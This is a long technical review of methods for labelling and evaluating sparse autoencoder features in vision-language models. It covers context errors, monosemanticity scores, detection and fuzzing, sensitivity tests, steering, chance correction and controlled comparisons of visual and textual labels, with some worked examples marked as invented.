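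The team detected such cases by steering. They gave the vision-language model a blank white image, added one feature's direction to the image encoder's activations at every position, and asked the model to describe the image. For the bird feature, the model answered "Dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries". Because the image was blank, no bird could have influenced this label.

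They then examined the 300 features for which the two methods' labels differed most in how well they overlapped the active patches. For InternVL3, the ordinary method turned a background label into an animal label in 125 cases with heatmaps but only 19 with masks. The results for Gemma 3 were similar, although the paper's count for heatmaps, 125, does not match its percentage, 47.7%. Since these features were chosen for their large differences, the error is presumably rarer in the whole dictionary. The comparison still shows a benefit of masks, which remove most of the misleading context along with the useful context.

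Steering does not fully replace examples. With Gemma 3, pictures made from steering labels activated the feature more strongly than random photographs 68% of the time, compared with 72% for ordinary labels with masks and 79% with heatmaps. Combining steering with example images and heatmaps raised the rate to 84%. But it still produced animal labels for 117 of the 300 InternVL3 features, so it removed few of the errors that heatmaps had introduced.

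Text labels can also fit the whole input but not the marked part, as Lanza and colleagues' sports label for the token "turn" does. Researchers can test for this context error with inputs that contain either the marked part or its original context, but not both, such as branches without birds or the word "turn" in a sentence about driving.

### Labels that fit only the strongest examples

A feature's strongest examples may differ from its typical ones. Suppose a dataset has five pictures of pugs, on which a feature's activation is 9, and thousands of pictures of wrinkled cloth, on which it is 3. A pipeline that uses the top five images will label the feature "pug". This label will predict the strongest activations but miss nearly all the others.

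Adding more top images may not help. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 the 25 images that activate each feature most. If the dataset has enough pugs that all 25 images show one, the label will still be "pug".

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, choose more varied examples. They take the 20 CT or MRI images that most activate a feature and select the five that differ most from each other. A vision-language model then writes a label from these images and information such as the body part and the patient's demographics. This should avoid the overly narrow label that five near-identical scans could produce, but the examples still come only from images that activate the feature most strongly.

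To check the labels, a separate run of the same model received the five images and ranked the true label against four labels from other features. It ranked the true label first for 83 of 100 features from one image model and 70 of 100 from another, compared with 20 expected by chance. The team tested only the features it had scored as most monosemantic, so the rates are probably lower for other features. The test also reuses the images from which the label was written, so it can't detect a label that doesn't fit images that activate the feature more weakly.

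A better check is to sample images and texts from the whole activation range, as the human raters in *Line of Sight* did. This shows whether a label that fits the top tenth of the range also fits the middle. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Liao and colleagues report how their labels perform at different levels of activation.

### Labels that are too broad

The opposite error is a label that covers the activating examples and much else. It can arise from a vague mask, as with "brown furry texture", or from the explainer's instructions. In another worked example from Liao and colleagues' summarising prompt, every description consists of "socializing" or "socialize", usually with a neighbouring word such as "in" or "at". The prompt's model answer is "social interaction". That label would also cover a caption about friends chatting, but the examples give no evidence that such a caption would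 activate the feature.

A label that is too broad can still pass an easy test. In Wesp and colleagues' check, "abdominal scan" could beat four unrelated labels even if the feature responded only to the kidneys. The error appears when the test includes inputs that fit a label but don't activate its feature, such as abdominal scans that do not show the kidneys or sentences about chatting.

A visual label can also be broader than the textual one without being wrong. The visual label for the Big Ben feature fits many other clock towers, while the textual label names one. This may be because the masked pictures the explainer received did not contain enough information to identify the building.

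### Unequal treatment of images and text

The three pipelines that work with generative models handle the two modalities differently.

| Pipeline | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Top five by mean activation, black masks | No textual labels |
| Lanza and colleagues | Top five by mean activation, black masks, question and answer supplied | Top five by mean activation, marked tokens, image supplied |
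| Liao and colleagues | Top ten by activation × IoU, enlarged masks, original image supplied | Top ten by activation alone, marked tokens and their neighbours |

Liao and colleagues select images partly for coherence but do not test captions for it. If a feature were equally noisy in both modalities, this pipeline would discard scattered image examples but keep scattered text ones, so the visual label would look cleaner because of the selection.

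Other differences make textual labels easier to write. An explainer can often get a textual label from a repeated word, but for a visual label it has to recognise an object from fragments. This probably explains why direct summarisation named Big Ben from the captions but not from the pictures. A difference between the number of visual and textual labels therefore reflects how hard each labelling task is, as well as what the dictionary contains.

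Images and text can't be treated identically, since a patch is not a word. But researchers can measure how much a difference in treatment matters by changing one step at a time while keeping the dictionary fixed. For Liao and colleagues' pipeline, they could rank images by activation alone and count how many visual labels change. They could also add a coherence test for text, such as how well the active tokens match a complete phrase. If either change altered the labels substantially, the pipeline would be partly responsible for the original difference between the modalities.

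## Scoring each label

Researchers can check three things about a labelled feature: whether its activating examples share one concept, whether the label fits those examples, and whether the feature affects the model's output as the label suggests. A feature labelled "chair" could pass one test and fail another. Its activating images might all show stools, or it might respond only to chairs but have no effect on the model's output.

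### How alike the activating images are

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measure coherence with a monosemanticity score. A separate image encoder, usually DINOv2, turns every image in a large and varied set into a vector. The score for one feature then takes three steps:

1. Rescale the feature's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
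2. Compute the cosine between the encoder's vectors for every pair of different images.
3. Average these cosines, weighting each pair by the product of its two rescaled activations.

In symbols, with aₙ for the rescaled activation on image n and sₙₘ for the cosine between images n and m, the score is

monosemanticity = (sum of aₙaₘsₙₘ) / (sum of aₙaₘ)

where both sums run over all pairs of different images.

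Suppose a feature's activation is 10 on one koala close-up, 5 on another, 1 on an image of a tree trunk and 0 on every other image. The three nonzero activations are rescaled to 1, 0.5 and 0.1. Any pair that includes an inactive image has a weight of zero, so only the three pairs among the active images count.

| Pair | Weight | Cosine | Weight × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala 1 and koala 2 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.450 |
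| Koala 1 and tree trunk | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| Koala 2 and tree trunk | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Total | 0.65 | | 0.475 |

The score is 0.475 / 0.65 = 0.73. The unweighted Clarity measure in *Sparse CLIP* would give (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.4, because the tree trunk would count as much as the koalas.

To test whether people see the same differences, the team put 1,000 questions to 71 crowd workers. Each question showed the most activating images for each of two units (SAE features or the model's own neurons) and asked which set was more focused on one thing. Three people answered each question, and their majority answer agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 100% when the two units' scores differed by more than 0.8, but only 56.6%, close to chance, when they differed by less than 0.1.

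The overall figure assumes that all score differences between 0 and 0.9 are equally common. In a real dictionary most features have low scores, so two randomly chosen features usually differ by much less, and people would agree with the score less often. A small difference between two dictionaries' average scores may therefore be real but not visible in individual features.

An SAE can also easily get a high average by reconstructing CLIP's activations less accurately. The next table shows the results when Pach and colleagues changed the number of features active on each image. Variance explained is the share of the variation in CLIP's activations that the SAE reproduces.

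| Active features | Variance explained | Average monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 |

The most coherent dictionary also loses most of the model's activity, so comparisons of monosemanticity should hold sparsity and reconstruction roughly constant.

The highest scores need a separate check. In the largest dictionaries, the best feature scored 1.00. If only two images activate a feature, its score is the cosine similarity between those two images, so two copies of the same photograph would score 1.00. Requiring a minimum number of activating images would prevent this.

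### Concepts that don't look alike

Whether images count as alike also depends on the encoder that compares them. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) found a CLIP feature that a person would readily call "Brazil". It responds to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. They searched an SAE trained on DINOv2 for a similar feature, but the closest candidate was most active on lamps.

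DINOv2 learned from images without text, so its embeddings of a flag and a beach are unlikely to be close. A monosemanticity score based on those embeddings would probably rate the Brazil feature as incoherent, along with another CLIP feature the team found, which responds to car accidents, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. Features like these, which group pictures by an idea more than by appearance, seem especially likely to have a matching textual meaning. Choosing or training a dictionary for high visual monosemanticity could therefore result in fewer of them.

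Pach and colleagues scored only images and left text to future work, noting that a word usually needs its context to have a clear meaning. To apply their formula to text, a researcher has to decide how much context to embed. If a feature activates only on the token "kayak", embedding the token alone gives a score near 1, while embedding whole sentences about holidays, races and rescues gives a lower score.

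### Overlap between the label and the active region

Region overlap is one test of whether a label is right. Zhang and colleagues use it to check whether the label names the part of the image that activates the feature. They give the label, such as "train tracks", to a segmentation system, which outlines everything in the image that matches it. The score is the intersection over union (IoU) of this outline and the active patches, averaged over the feature's top five images.

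An accurate label can get a low score. For example, a feature labelled "dog's ear" might be active on only 10 patches, all on a dog's ears. If the system outlines the whole dog, which covers 100 patches, the score is 0.10. Zhang and colleagues likewise note that some labels with low overlap describe the active regions accurately.

The labels had an average overlap of 0.20, compared with 0.005 on random images. This comparison is weak because a feature is usually inactive on a random image, which leaves almost nothing for any label to overlap with. A harder test would keep the activating images and swap in another feature's label. For example, the label "dog" might overlap fairly well with a feature for dogs' collars, and this test would show how much of the score a related label could get.

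### Similarity between an image and a label

Another way to test a visual label is to embed the image and the label with a contrastive model such as CLIP or ALIGN and compute the cosine similarity between the two vectors. A good label should be closer to the feature's images than to random ones. Using both models makes the score less dependent on the quirks of either, though they may share weaknesses because they were trained in similar ways.

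Zhang and colleagues computed CLIP scores for the same five images per feature, apparently multiplying the cosine similarities by 100. They also used a language model to sort the labels into scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, and averaged the scores in each category.

| Category | Region overlap | CLIP score | CLIP score on random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 0.20 | 24.4 | 18.1 |
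| Object | 0.19 | 24.0 | 18.2 |
| Part | 0.21 | 23.5 | 18.1 |
| Material | 0.39 | 24.1 | 18.1 |
| Texture | 0.21 | 20.9 | 18.4 |
| Colour | 0.10 | 20.3 | 19.6 |
| All | 0.20 | 23.6 | 18.2 |

Object labels score 5.8 points higher than they do on random images, but colour labels score only 0.7 points higher. The colour labels may be worse, since experts rejected many of those they checked. But they also score highest on random images, probably because most photographs contain some red or blue. An average over all categories would hide this problem, and a dictionary with more colour features would look worse even if all its labels were correct.

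The small margin for textures and colours is one sign that CLIP is poor at distinguishing fine detail. CLIP compresses the whole label into one vector and the whole image into another, so a small detail has little effect on the cosine similarity between them. "Dog with its tongue out" and "dog with its mouth closed" would probably get similar scores on the same photograph. The problem is worse for longer labels, because several correct details can mask a wrong one. CLIP also learned from captions, which usually describe a whole picture, whereas a label may describe only a few patches.

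Scoring each label against a copy with one detail changed would show whether CLIP can detect that detail. If "tall clock tower with pointed spire" scores no higher than "tall clock tower with flat roof" on pictures of Big Ben, the score supports "clock tower" but not the rest of the label. A generative model can answer questions about such details directly, but it also makes errors. GPT-4o, for example, approved many more of Zhang and colleagues' labels than the experts did.

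### Detection and fuzzing

For text, the usual test is whether a label helps a second language model, the judge, predict when the feature will be active. Two common versions, detection and fuzzing, come from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025).

Detection works as follows:

1. Collect texts that activate the feature and texts that do not.
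2. Mix them and give them to the judge with the label, but without marking any tokens.
3. Ask the judge which texts should activate the feature.
4. Compare the answers with the real activations.

Gao and colleagues' feature for the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop" shows how the result depends on the texts. Suppose that the label is "stop" and the test has 50 activating and 50 inactive texts, 20 of which contain other uses such as "stop the car". An invented but plausible result is:

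| | Judge answers yes | Judge answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 48 | 2 |
| Feature inactive | 20 | 30 |

The judge is right 78 times out of 100. Recall is 48/50, or 96%, because the judge finds nearly all the activating texts. Precision is 48/68, or 71%, because it also accepts 20 inactive texts, such as "stop the car". If the inactive texts were random and only one of them contained "stop", the judge would be right 97 times and precision would rise to 98%, even though the label would be just as broad. The test needs near misses among the inactive texts to show that the label is too broad.

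Testing a label on equal numbers of active and inactive texts makes its precision look higher than it would be on ordinary text. Suppose the feature is active on one text in 1,000, and the judge accepts 96% of active texts and 2% of inactive ones. Out of 100,000 texts, it would accept 96 active ones and about 2,000 inactive ones, so fewer than 5% of the texts it accepted would be active. A high detection score therefore shows that the label separates the two sets in the test, but not that the feature is active on most texts that fit the label.

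Fuzzing tests the marked tokens. Every text activates the feature, but brackets mark the real activating tokens in half of them and other tokens in the rest. The judge receives the label and decides whether the marks are right. For the kayak feature, "people on the water" might do well in detection because it describes the sentences. It would do worse in fuzzing, as in this invented example with 50 correctly and 50 wrongly marked texts:

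| Label | Correct marks accepted | Wrong marks accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on the water | 35 | 25 | 60% |
| Kayaks and kayaking | 48 | 3 | 95% |

Fuzzing could also expose Lanza and colleagues' sports label for the token "turn", since nothing in "Preparation and Strategy in Sports" would lead the judge to that word. But if the wrong marks are placed on random tokens, many will fall on words like "the" and "of", which a judge could reject without using the label. Placing the wrong marks on other meaningful words makes the test depend more on the label.

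### Examples the explainer has not seen

A label always has an advantage on the examples an explainer used to write it, because it can describe anything those examples happen to share, such as the birds in Ferrando and colleagues' pictures of branches.

Zhang and colleagues computed their overlap and CLIP scores on the same five images the explainer saw. The scores show that the explainer described those images reasonably well. This counts as only weak support for a label on Lamsiyah and colleagues' scale.

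The simplest remedy is to divide a feature's examples before labelling, using one part to write the label and the other to score it. The scoring part should include weaker activations as well as the strongest. Near-duplicate images should be in the same part, and so should an image and its caption. Otherwise, the explainer may be given a caption during labelling that describes an image used for scoring. Keeping images with their captions matters most for pipelines like Lanza and colleagues', which give the explainer both images and text.

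Dividing examples between labelling and scoring is harder for rare features. If a feature activates on only six images, using five for labelling leaves one for scoring, which is far too few. Even with 10 scoring examples, the standard error is about 13 percentage points if the true success rate is 80%. Researchers can exclude rare features, but the average score then covers only the common ones. Researchers comparing dictionaries should report how many features they excluded.

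### Feature sensitivity

Detection can miss a feature that is active on only some of the texts it should respond to. The activating texts in the test are, by definition, ones that the feature responds to, and random inactive texts rarely contain the ones it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, address this by generating new texts that resemble a feature's activating examples:

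1. Collect 15 activating texts, 10 with the highest activations and 5 from a sample that favours higher ones.
2. Ask a language model to write 10 new texts with the same properties.
3. Run the new texts through the model and its SAE.
4. Compute the share of the new texts that activate the feature.

If eight of the ten new texts activate a feature, its sensitivity is 0.8.

In earlier versions of this test, researchers generated or searched for texts that matched the label. A failure could mean either that the feature was unreliable or that the label was wrong. Tian and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by not using the label. When they added automatic labels to the prompt, the new texts were less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general. Ferrando and colleagues' test is similar to the earlier versions, but uses pictures that an image generator makes from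 the label. The test's success rate therefore depends on the quality of both the feature and the label.

Tian and colleagues tested 2,061 features from a large Gemma Scope SAE. Most had high sensitivity, but some features with good labels did not. Of the 1,347 features with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those were active on at most a fifth. The correlation between sensitivity and interpretability was only 0.24.

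To check whether bad generated texts caused the failures, the team showed people texts that had failed to activate their features, mixed with controls. The judges called 79% of the 62 failed texts indistinguishable from the activating examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. The failures therefore mostly reflect the features rather than the generated texts. Poor sensitivity may be more common than these results suggest, because the team started with 10,000 features and excluded those that were rare or that stopped activating when the text was shortened.

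One cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption. If a dictionary has features for both "mathematics" and "algebra", the sparsity rule can result in only the "algebra" feature activating on texts about algebra. The "mathematics" feature then fails to activate on some texts that match its label. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. A larger dictionary could therefore have more features with good labels, each covering fewer of the relevant texts.

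None of these studies measured the sensitivity of a shared dictionary's features in both images and text. A feature labelled "kayak" in both modalities might respond to nearly every picture of a kayak but to only a few sentences that mention one. Both labels could pass detection, and only a sensitivity test would reveal the difference.

### Which patches cause an activation

A feature can be active on one patch because of what is in another. In a vision transformer, the type of network behind most CLIP image encoders, every patch takes in information from the others at each layer. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) trace an activation back through the network to the parts of the image that produced it, which they call the effective receptive field.

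In one of their examples, a feature they label "despair" is most active on a patch of floor in the background. The tracing method points to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the team reports that the feature activates only when both the pills and a frowning face are present. The area described by a correct label such as "spilled pills" would therefore barely overlap with the active region.

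The team tested the tracing method by starting with a blank image, adding the original patches back in order of importance, and measuring how quickly the feature's activation returned. It returned faster when they ranked patches by tracing than by activation, with a modest gain even for features that were active in the right place. This insertion experiment is better evidence than a heatmap, though an image with most of its patches missing is unlike the images the model normally receives.

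The researchers checked how often this mismatch occurs in the first 100 features at each layer of a large CLIP model. The active patches and their causes were clearly in different places for about 14% of features at layer 22, but for very few before layer 9. The exact share is uncertain because, as the team acknowledges, the sample is small and the judgements were subjective. But the rise with depth makes sense, because information has had more layers in which to mix between patches. Region overlap is therefore least reliable in the later layers.

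### Steering the output

Insertion experiments test what activates a feature. Researchers test the feature's effect on the model by changing its activation (steering) and observing the output.

Zhang and colleagues set a feature to a high value on every token of LLaVA-NeXT. When they did this with a feature for eating and the word "hungry", then asked for a story about Alice and Bob, the model wrote about a greedy man instead of two best friends. A feature with the visual label "chair" produced a story about a chairman, and one for keys produced a story about developing analytic software. The visual labels may have been accurate for the pictures, but they did not fully describe the features' effects on text. Labels written from text might have predicted these effects better.

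These examples are not typical. The team also steered 100 object features while the model described a blank white image, and the output changed for only 11. In selected cases, GPT-4o rated the relevance of the steered output at 6.36 out of 10, compared with 2.02 for a random control.

Pach and colleagues steered LLaVA by changing features in its CLIP image encoder, without changing the language model. They gave the model a white image, asked for a love poem and gradually raised a feature for pencils. The poem first included some of a pencil's attributes and eventually was only about pencils. When they lowered a feature for knives, the model first described the knives in a photograph as wooden utensils and then stopped mentioning them, while still describing the strawberries and cutting board.

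They also tested 100 features with a language model as judge. For comparison, they used difference-in-means steering, which adds the difference between the average activations for two sets of inputs. The next table shows the percentage of outputs that met each condition.

| Test | SAE feature | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted concept appears | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Answer still follows the prompt | 85.8% | 66.2% |
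| Both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| Suppressed concept disappears | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Unrelated content remains | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| Both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

SAE features were no better at inserting or removing a concept, but they did less damage to the rest of the answer. More than half of the attempts to insert a concept failed on at least one condition. The effects can also be broader than the label, as when a feature for golden retrievers could make the model write about any kind of dog. Pach and colleagues suggest that the language model may not make the same fine distinctions as the image encoder.

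Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, raised one feature at a time in CLIP and recorded how the model's probabilities changed across a vocabulary of thousands of words. Their steerability score is close to 1 for a feature that moves all the probability to one word, about 0.5 for one that splits it between two words, and about 0.1 for one that splits it among ten. Of 12,000 features, 1,322 scored above 0.10, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to a single concept.

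Steerability measures how concentrated the effect is, but not whether it matches the label. In an example from Joseph and colleagues, a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally would score about 0.5 and easily count as steerable. To test a label, researchers also need to check whether the feature promotes the words the label predicts.

### What a steering result can prove

Some steering methods change more than the chosen feature. Zhang and colleagues replace the model's activation vector with the SAE's rebuilt version, so the edit also removes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend a formula that avoids this:

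edited vector = x + D(z′ − z)

Here x is the original activation vector, D is the dictionary, and z and z′ are the feature activations before and after the edit. If only one feature changes, the formula adds that feature's direction, multiplied by the change in its activation, to x and leaves the rest of x unchanged. Stevens and colleagues do the same by adding the reconstruction error back after the edit. They used this method to suppress features for things such as sand or grass, which changed how a model divided a scene into labelled regions while the rest of the scene stayed the same.

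Even a clean edit doesn't prove that the model normally uses the feature in this way. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that changed a model's answer through a previously inactive route. Very high activations make this more likely because they never occur in normal use. A failed edit is equally hard to interpret, since the model may have several routes to the same answer. The labels of the 89 object features that had no visible effect in Zhang and colleagues' test could still correctly describe what activates those features.

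### Correcting for chance

Visual and textual coherence scores can't be compared directly, because they come from different embedding models and each model has its own typical similarity for unrelated inputs. A feature with a visual coherence of 0.5 and a textual coherence of 0.87 is therefore not necessarily clearer in text. If the text embedding model typically gives two random captions a cosine similarity of 0.8, then 0.87 is only slightly better than chance.

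The effect is large even for two image encoders. Pach and colleagues scored the features of one SAE for CLIP's last layer twice, once with DINOv2 and once with a smaller CLIP model as the judge of similarity:

| Judge of similarity | The model's own neurons | SAE features | SAE features, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| CLIP | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.27 |

The uncorrected averages, 0.23 and 0.62, describe the same features. The model's own neurons are a rough substitute for random images here, because nearly every image activates them to some degree. Their score of 0.48 with CLIP is almost the same as the 0.485 that *Sparse CLIP* reports as the average for the whole of ImageNet. The last column, which is not in the paper, uses a standard correction:

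corrected score = (score − score for random examples) / (1 − score for random examples)

A corrected score of 0 means that the activating examples are no more alike than random ones, and 1 means that the judge rates them as identical. Either modality can score higher after correction, depending on how the random examples score. The visual score of 0.5 becomes 0.49 if random images score 0.01. The textual score of 0.87 becomes 0.35 if random texts score 0.8, but 0.68 if they score 0.6. Captions of similar length and style may resemble each other whatever their subject, so the random texts should come from the same source as the activating ones and have similar lengths.

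Dividing by the random score instead would be misleading, because the SAE features in the table would appear about 17 times as coherent as chance with DINOv2 but only 1.3 times with CLIP. This sensitivity to the formula may also help explain why Yan and colleagues' two measures disagreed about whether an SAE made images more or less coherent.

The equivalent control for label fit is to have the judge score the same examples with a random label taken from another feature. Three invented cases show the effect of this control.

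| Label | Score with its own label | Score with a random label | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual, "kayak" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Visual, "outdoor scene" | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Textual, "kayak" | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

"Outdoor scene" has the higher raw score of the two visual labels, but random labels score almost as high on its images. Kravets and colleagues' matching rate needs the same comparison with random labels. The random labels should come from the same category as the true label. For a colour label, other colours are a fairer comparison than a mixture of colours, objects and scenes.

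Some scores also have a practical maximum well below 1. When Pach and colleagues compared ImageNet pictures with class names in CLIP, the average cosine similarity was 0.283 for correct pairs and 0.185 for random ones. In a test where LLaVA had to name a white image in one word, steering a feature raised the similarity between that word and the feature's images from 0.212 to 0.259. This gain of 0.047 is 48% of the 0.098 range between random and correct pairs. Pach and colleagues describe it as a 22% gain within the range, but 22% is the increase relative to the unsteered score.

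Researchers can train an SAE on a copy of the model with random weights to test whether the score depends on anything the model has learned, which random examples and labels cannot test. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a comparison in which SAEs trained on randomised and trained models had similar average interpretability scores in several settings. If an SAE scores no higher than this control, its features may reflect patterns already present in the input, such as repeated words or patches of one colour.

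Even after these corrections, a visual score of 0.5 and a textual score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing to a person. Pach and colleagues' user study provides a human reference for images. A matching study in which people compared sets of activating texts would show how large a difference in textual scores must be for readers to notice it.

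## Measuring both sides together

A trade-off exists if a change that improves the visual labels makes the textual labels worse. Average scores alone cannot show this, because they cover only labelled features, and a change can remove labels as well as improve them.

### Coverage, pass rate and passing labels

Three numbers describe each modality. Coverage is the share of features that have a label. The pass rate is the share of those labels that pass a stated test, such as a minimum detection score. Together they give the number of passing labels:

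passing labels = coverage × pass rate × number of features

The table shows why all three matter. It compares a hypothetical dictionary of 1,000 features before and after a change meant to improve visual interpretability.

| | Visual, before | Visual, after | Textual, before | Textual, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 400 | 250 | 700 | 600 |
| Coverage | 40% | 25% | 70% | 60% |
| Pass rate | 30% | 60% | 80% | 82% |
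| Passing labels | 120 | 150 | 560 | 492 |

The dictionary gains 30 passing visual labels but loses 68 passing textual ones. This textual loss is not visible in the pass rates, since both rise. Visual coverage falls, but this is harmless overall because the number of failing visual labels drops from 280 to 100. On the textual side, most of the net loss consists of labels that passed.

The 30% and the 80% come from different tests, so they do not show that the textual labels are better. Researchers should set a separate pass mark for each modality before they know the results, and correct it for chance. They should then compare each count with the earlier count for the same modality.

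The same arithmetic changes the interpretation of a real result. Lanza and colleagues compared their visual labels with those from Zhang and colleagues' pipeline on the same 5,000 features. In their test, CLIP compares a feature's images with all the labels, and a label passes if it ranks among the top few for its own feature. The next table shows each pipeline's pass rate multiplied by its number of labels. For Lanza and colleagues' pipeline, that number is the 470 features they class as visual plus the 132 they class as multimodal.

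| | Older pipeline | Newer pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Visual labels | 1,391 | 602 |
| Own label ranks first | 15% | 45% |
| Passing labels | 209 | 271 |
| Own label in the top five | 31% | 79% |
| Passing labels | 431 | 476 |

The pass rate for first place triples, but the number of passing labels rises by only 30%, and by 10% for the top five. Even these gains may be partly due to the test. Each label from the older pipeline is apparently ranked against 1,390 others, while each label from the newer one is ranked against about 600, which makes a high rank easier to reach. Using the same number of competing labels for both pipelines would remove this advantage.

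### Agreement between the two labels

Features with both a visual and a textual label need one more measure, the share whose labels agree, reported with the number of features that agree. Suppose 300 features in the invented dictionary have both labels before the change and 200 have both afterwards. If agreement rises from 40% to 55%, the number of features with matching labels still falls from 120 to 110.

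Liao and colleagues report that, at layer 15, their image-friendly training raises the share of multimodal features whose labels agree from 32.2% to 34.8%. But fewer features are multimodal, so features with agreeing labels fall from 21.9% to 14.1% of all identified features.

Agreement is also a poor substitute for accuracy, because two labels can agree perfectly when both are as vague as "object". Agreement is even less informative when the explainer has seen both modalities, as in Lanza and colleagues' pipeline, because the labels could match simply by sharing a source. Writing each label from only one modality would better test whether the feature itself has one meaning.

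### Rules for assigning a modality

Researchers use three kinds of rule to classify features as visual, textual or multimodal. The first uses the image's share of the activation, the second compares the feature's two labels, and the third has a person or a language model decide. The next table shows the first two rules applied to three features. The labels for Big Ben and for pugs come from Liao and colleagues, but all the numbers are invented.

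| Visual label | Textual label | Image share | Label similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayak | Kayaking | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire | Big Ben | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Pug dog | Umpire | 0.50 | 0.55 |

If every feature with an image share between 0.2 and 0.8 counts as multimodal, all three qualify. If the labels must have a similarity above 0.8, only the kayak feature qualifies. Lowering the similarity threshold to 0.7 adds the Big Ben feature.

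The number of features counted as multimodal depends heavily on the similarity threshold. Lanza and colleagues call a feature multimodal if both CLIP and ALIGN give its two labels a similarity above 0.8, which 132 features satisfy. With the same features and labels, the count is 223 at a threshold of 0.7 and 23 at 0.9.

The analysis covers 249 features, apparently all those with two labels. If so, 117 features with both labels are counted in the visual or textual column because their labels were not similar enough. The number of features with a visual label would then be between 602 and 719, and the newer pipeline could have up to 19% more passing labels than the table above shows.

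The rule for calling a feature multimodal can be strict or loose. The raters in *Line of Sight* called a feature multimodal only if its two descriptions matched. In their statistics, Liao and colleagues count a feature as multimodal if a language model can summarise both its images and its texts, even if the summaries have nothing in common. The pug and umpire feature meets this looser rule, yet their own illustration presents it as a visual feature.

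Activation shares depend on how researchers scale the two modalities. *From Flat to Hierarchical* multiplies the text energy by one fifth before computing the modality score. This makes sense if the energy is a total and each image has five captions, as in COCO. If the energy were already an average, the same step would move a balanced feature's score from 0.5 to 1 / (1 + 0.2) = 0.83, well towards the visual end.

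With a relative cutoff, such as the one standard deviation above the mean that Yan and colleagues use for image-dominant features, a feature's label can change because other features changed. If the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.6 and a feature at 0.62 is image-dominant. If retraining spreads the other features out and the standard deviation grows to 0.15, the cutoff moves to 0.65 and the same feature becomes cross-modal.

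A better visual label can also move a feature out of the textual column. For example, the visual label "tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire" might become "Big Ben", which matches the textual label. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting labels instead of features, so that every textual label counts towards the textual total, whichever column its feature is in. The columns are still useful for describing a dictionary, as long as the cutoffs stay fixed throughout the comparison.

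### A controlled test of labelling

To find out whether a labelling method harms the textual side, researchers need to vary the method and keep everything else fixed. Four labels per feature are enough:

| | Own modality only | Other modality added |
|---|---|---|
| Visual label | Images | Images and accompanying text |
| Textual label | Texts | Texts and accompanying images |

The difference between the two visual labels shows how much the added text helps, and the difference between the two textual labels shows how much the added images help or harm. Lanza and colleagues wrote all their textual labels with images present, so they have only one of the two textual versions. They also scored visual labels on the same examples the explainer used to write them.

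A fair version of the test would work as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of features before writing any labels, so that hard features stay in the sample.
2. Set aside some of each feature's examples for scoring.
3. Write all four labels with the same explainer and the same remaining examples.
4. Score each label on its own modality alone, with a judge that does not know which version it is reading.
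5. Compare the two versions feature by feature, and count a missing label as a failure.

The dataset has to stay fixed as well. When Lanza and colleagues ran their pipeline on the first 1,000 features of the same SAE with COCO images in place of their main dataset, textual features fell from 639 to 537, visual ones from 85 to 57 and multimodal ones from 19 to 9. A team that changed its dataset and prompt together could easily attribute a drop of this size to the prompt by mistake.

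Comparing the versions feature by feature removes most of the noise, because the many features that pass or fail under both versions cancel out. Suppose a test of textual labels on 1,000 features gives this result:

| | Passes with images | Fails with images |
|---|---|---|
| Passes without images | 535 | 40 |
| Fails without images | 25 | 400 |

When images are added, 40 labels that passed now fail and 25 that failed now pass, a net loss of 15. The standard error of that difference is √(40 + 25 − 15²/1000), or about 8, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of 31 to a gain of 1. The interval includes zero, but this does not show that images are harmless. If a loss of 20 labels would matter, ruling it out would require testing more features. Researchers should therefore decide in advance how large a loss they would accept.

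Explainers can also give different answers to the same prompt. Running one version twice would show how many labels change from pass to fail by chance, which would give a baseline for judging the 40 and 25.

### A controlled test of training

Retraining replaces the features, so feature 17 in one dictionary has no natural counterpart in another. Researchers can no longer compare dictionaries feature by feature, and each dictionary counts as a single observation even if it has thousands of features. They need several training runs with different random seeds, both with and without the visual objective.

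Suppose five standard runs produce 560, 548, 571, 539 and 552 passing textual labels, and five runs with a visual objective produce 521, 498, 530, 507 and 514. The averages are 554 and 514, and runs of the same kind typically differ from their average by about 12. The 95% interval for the drop is 22 to 58 labels, so the visual objective very probably reduces the number of passing textual labels. With only one run of each kind, nobody could tell whether a gap of 40 came from the objective or the seed.

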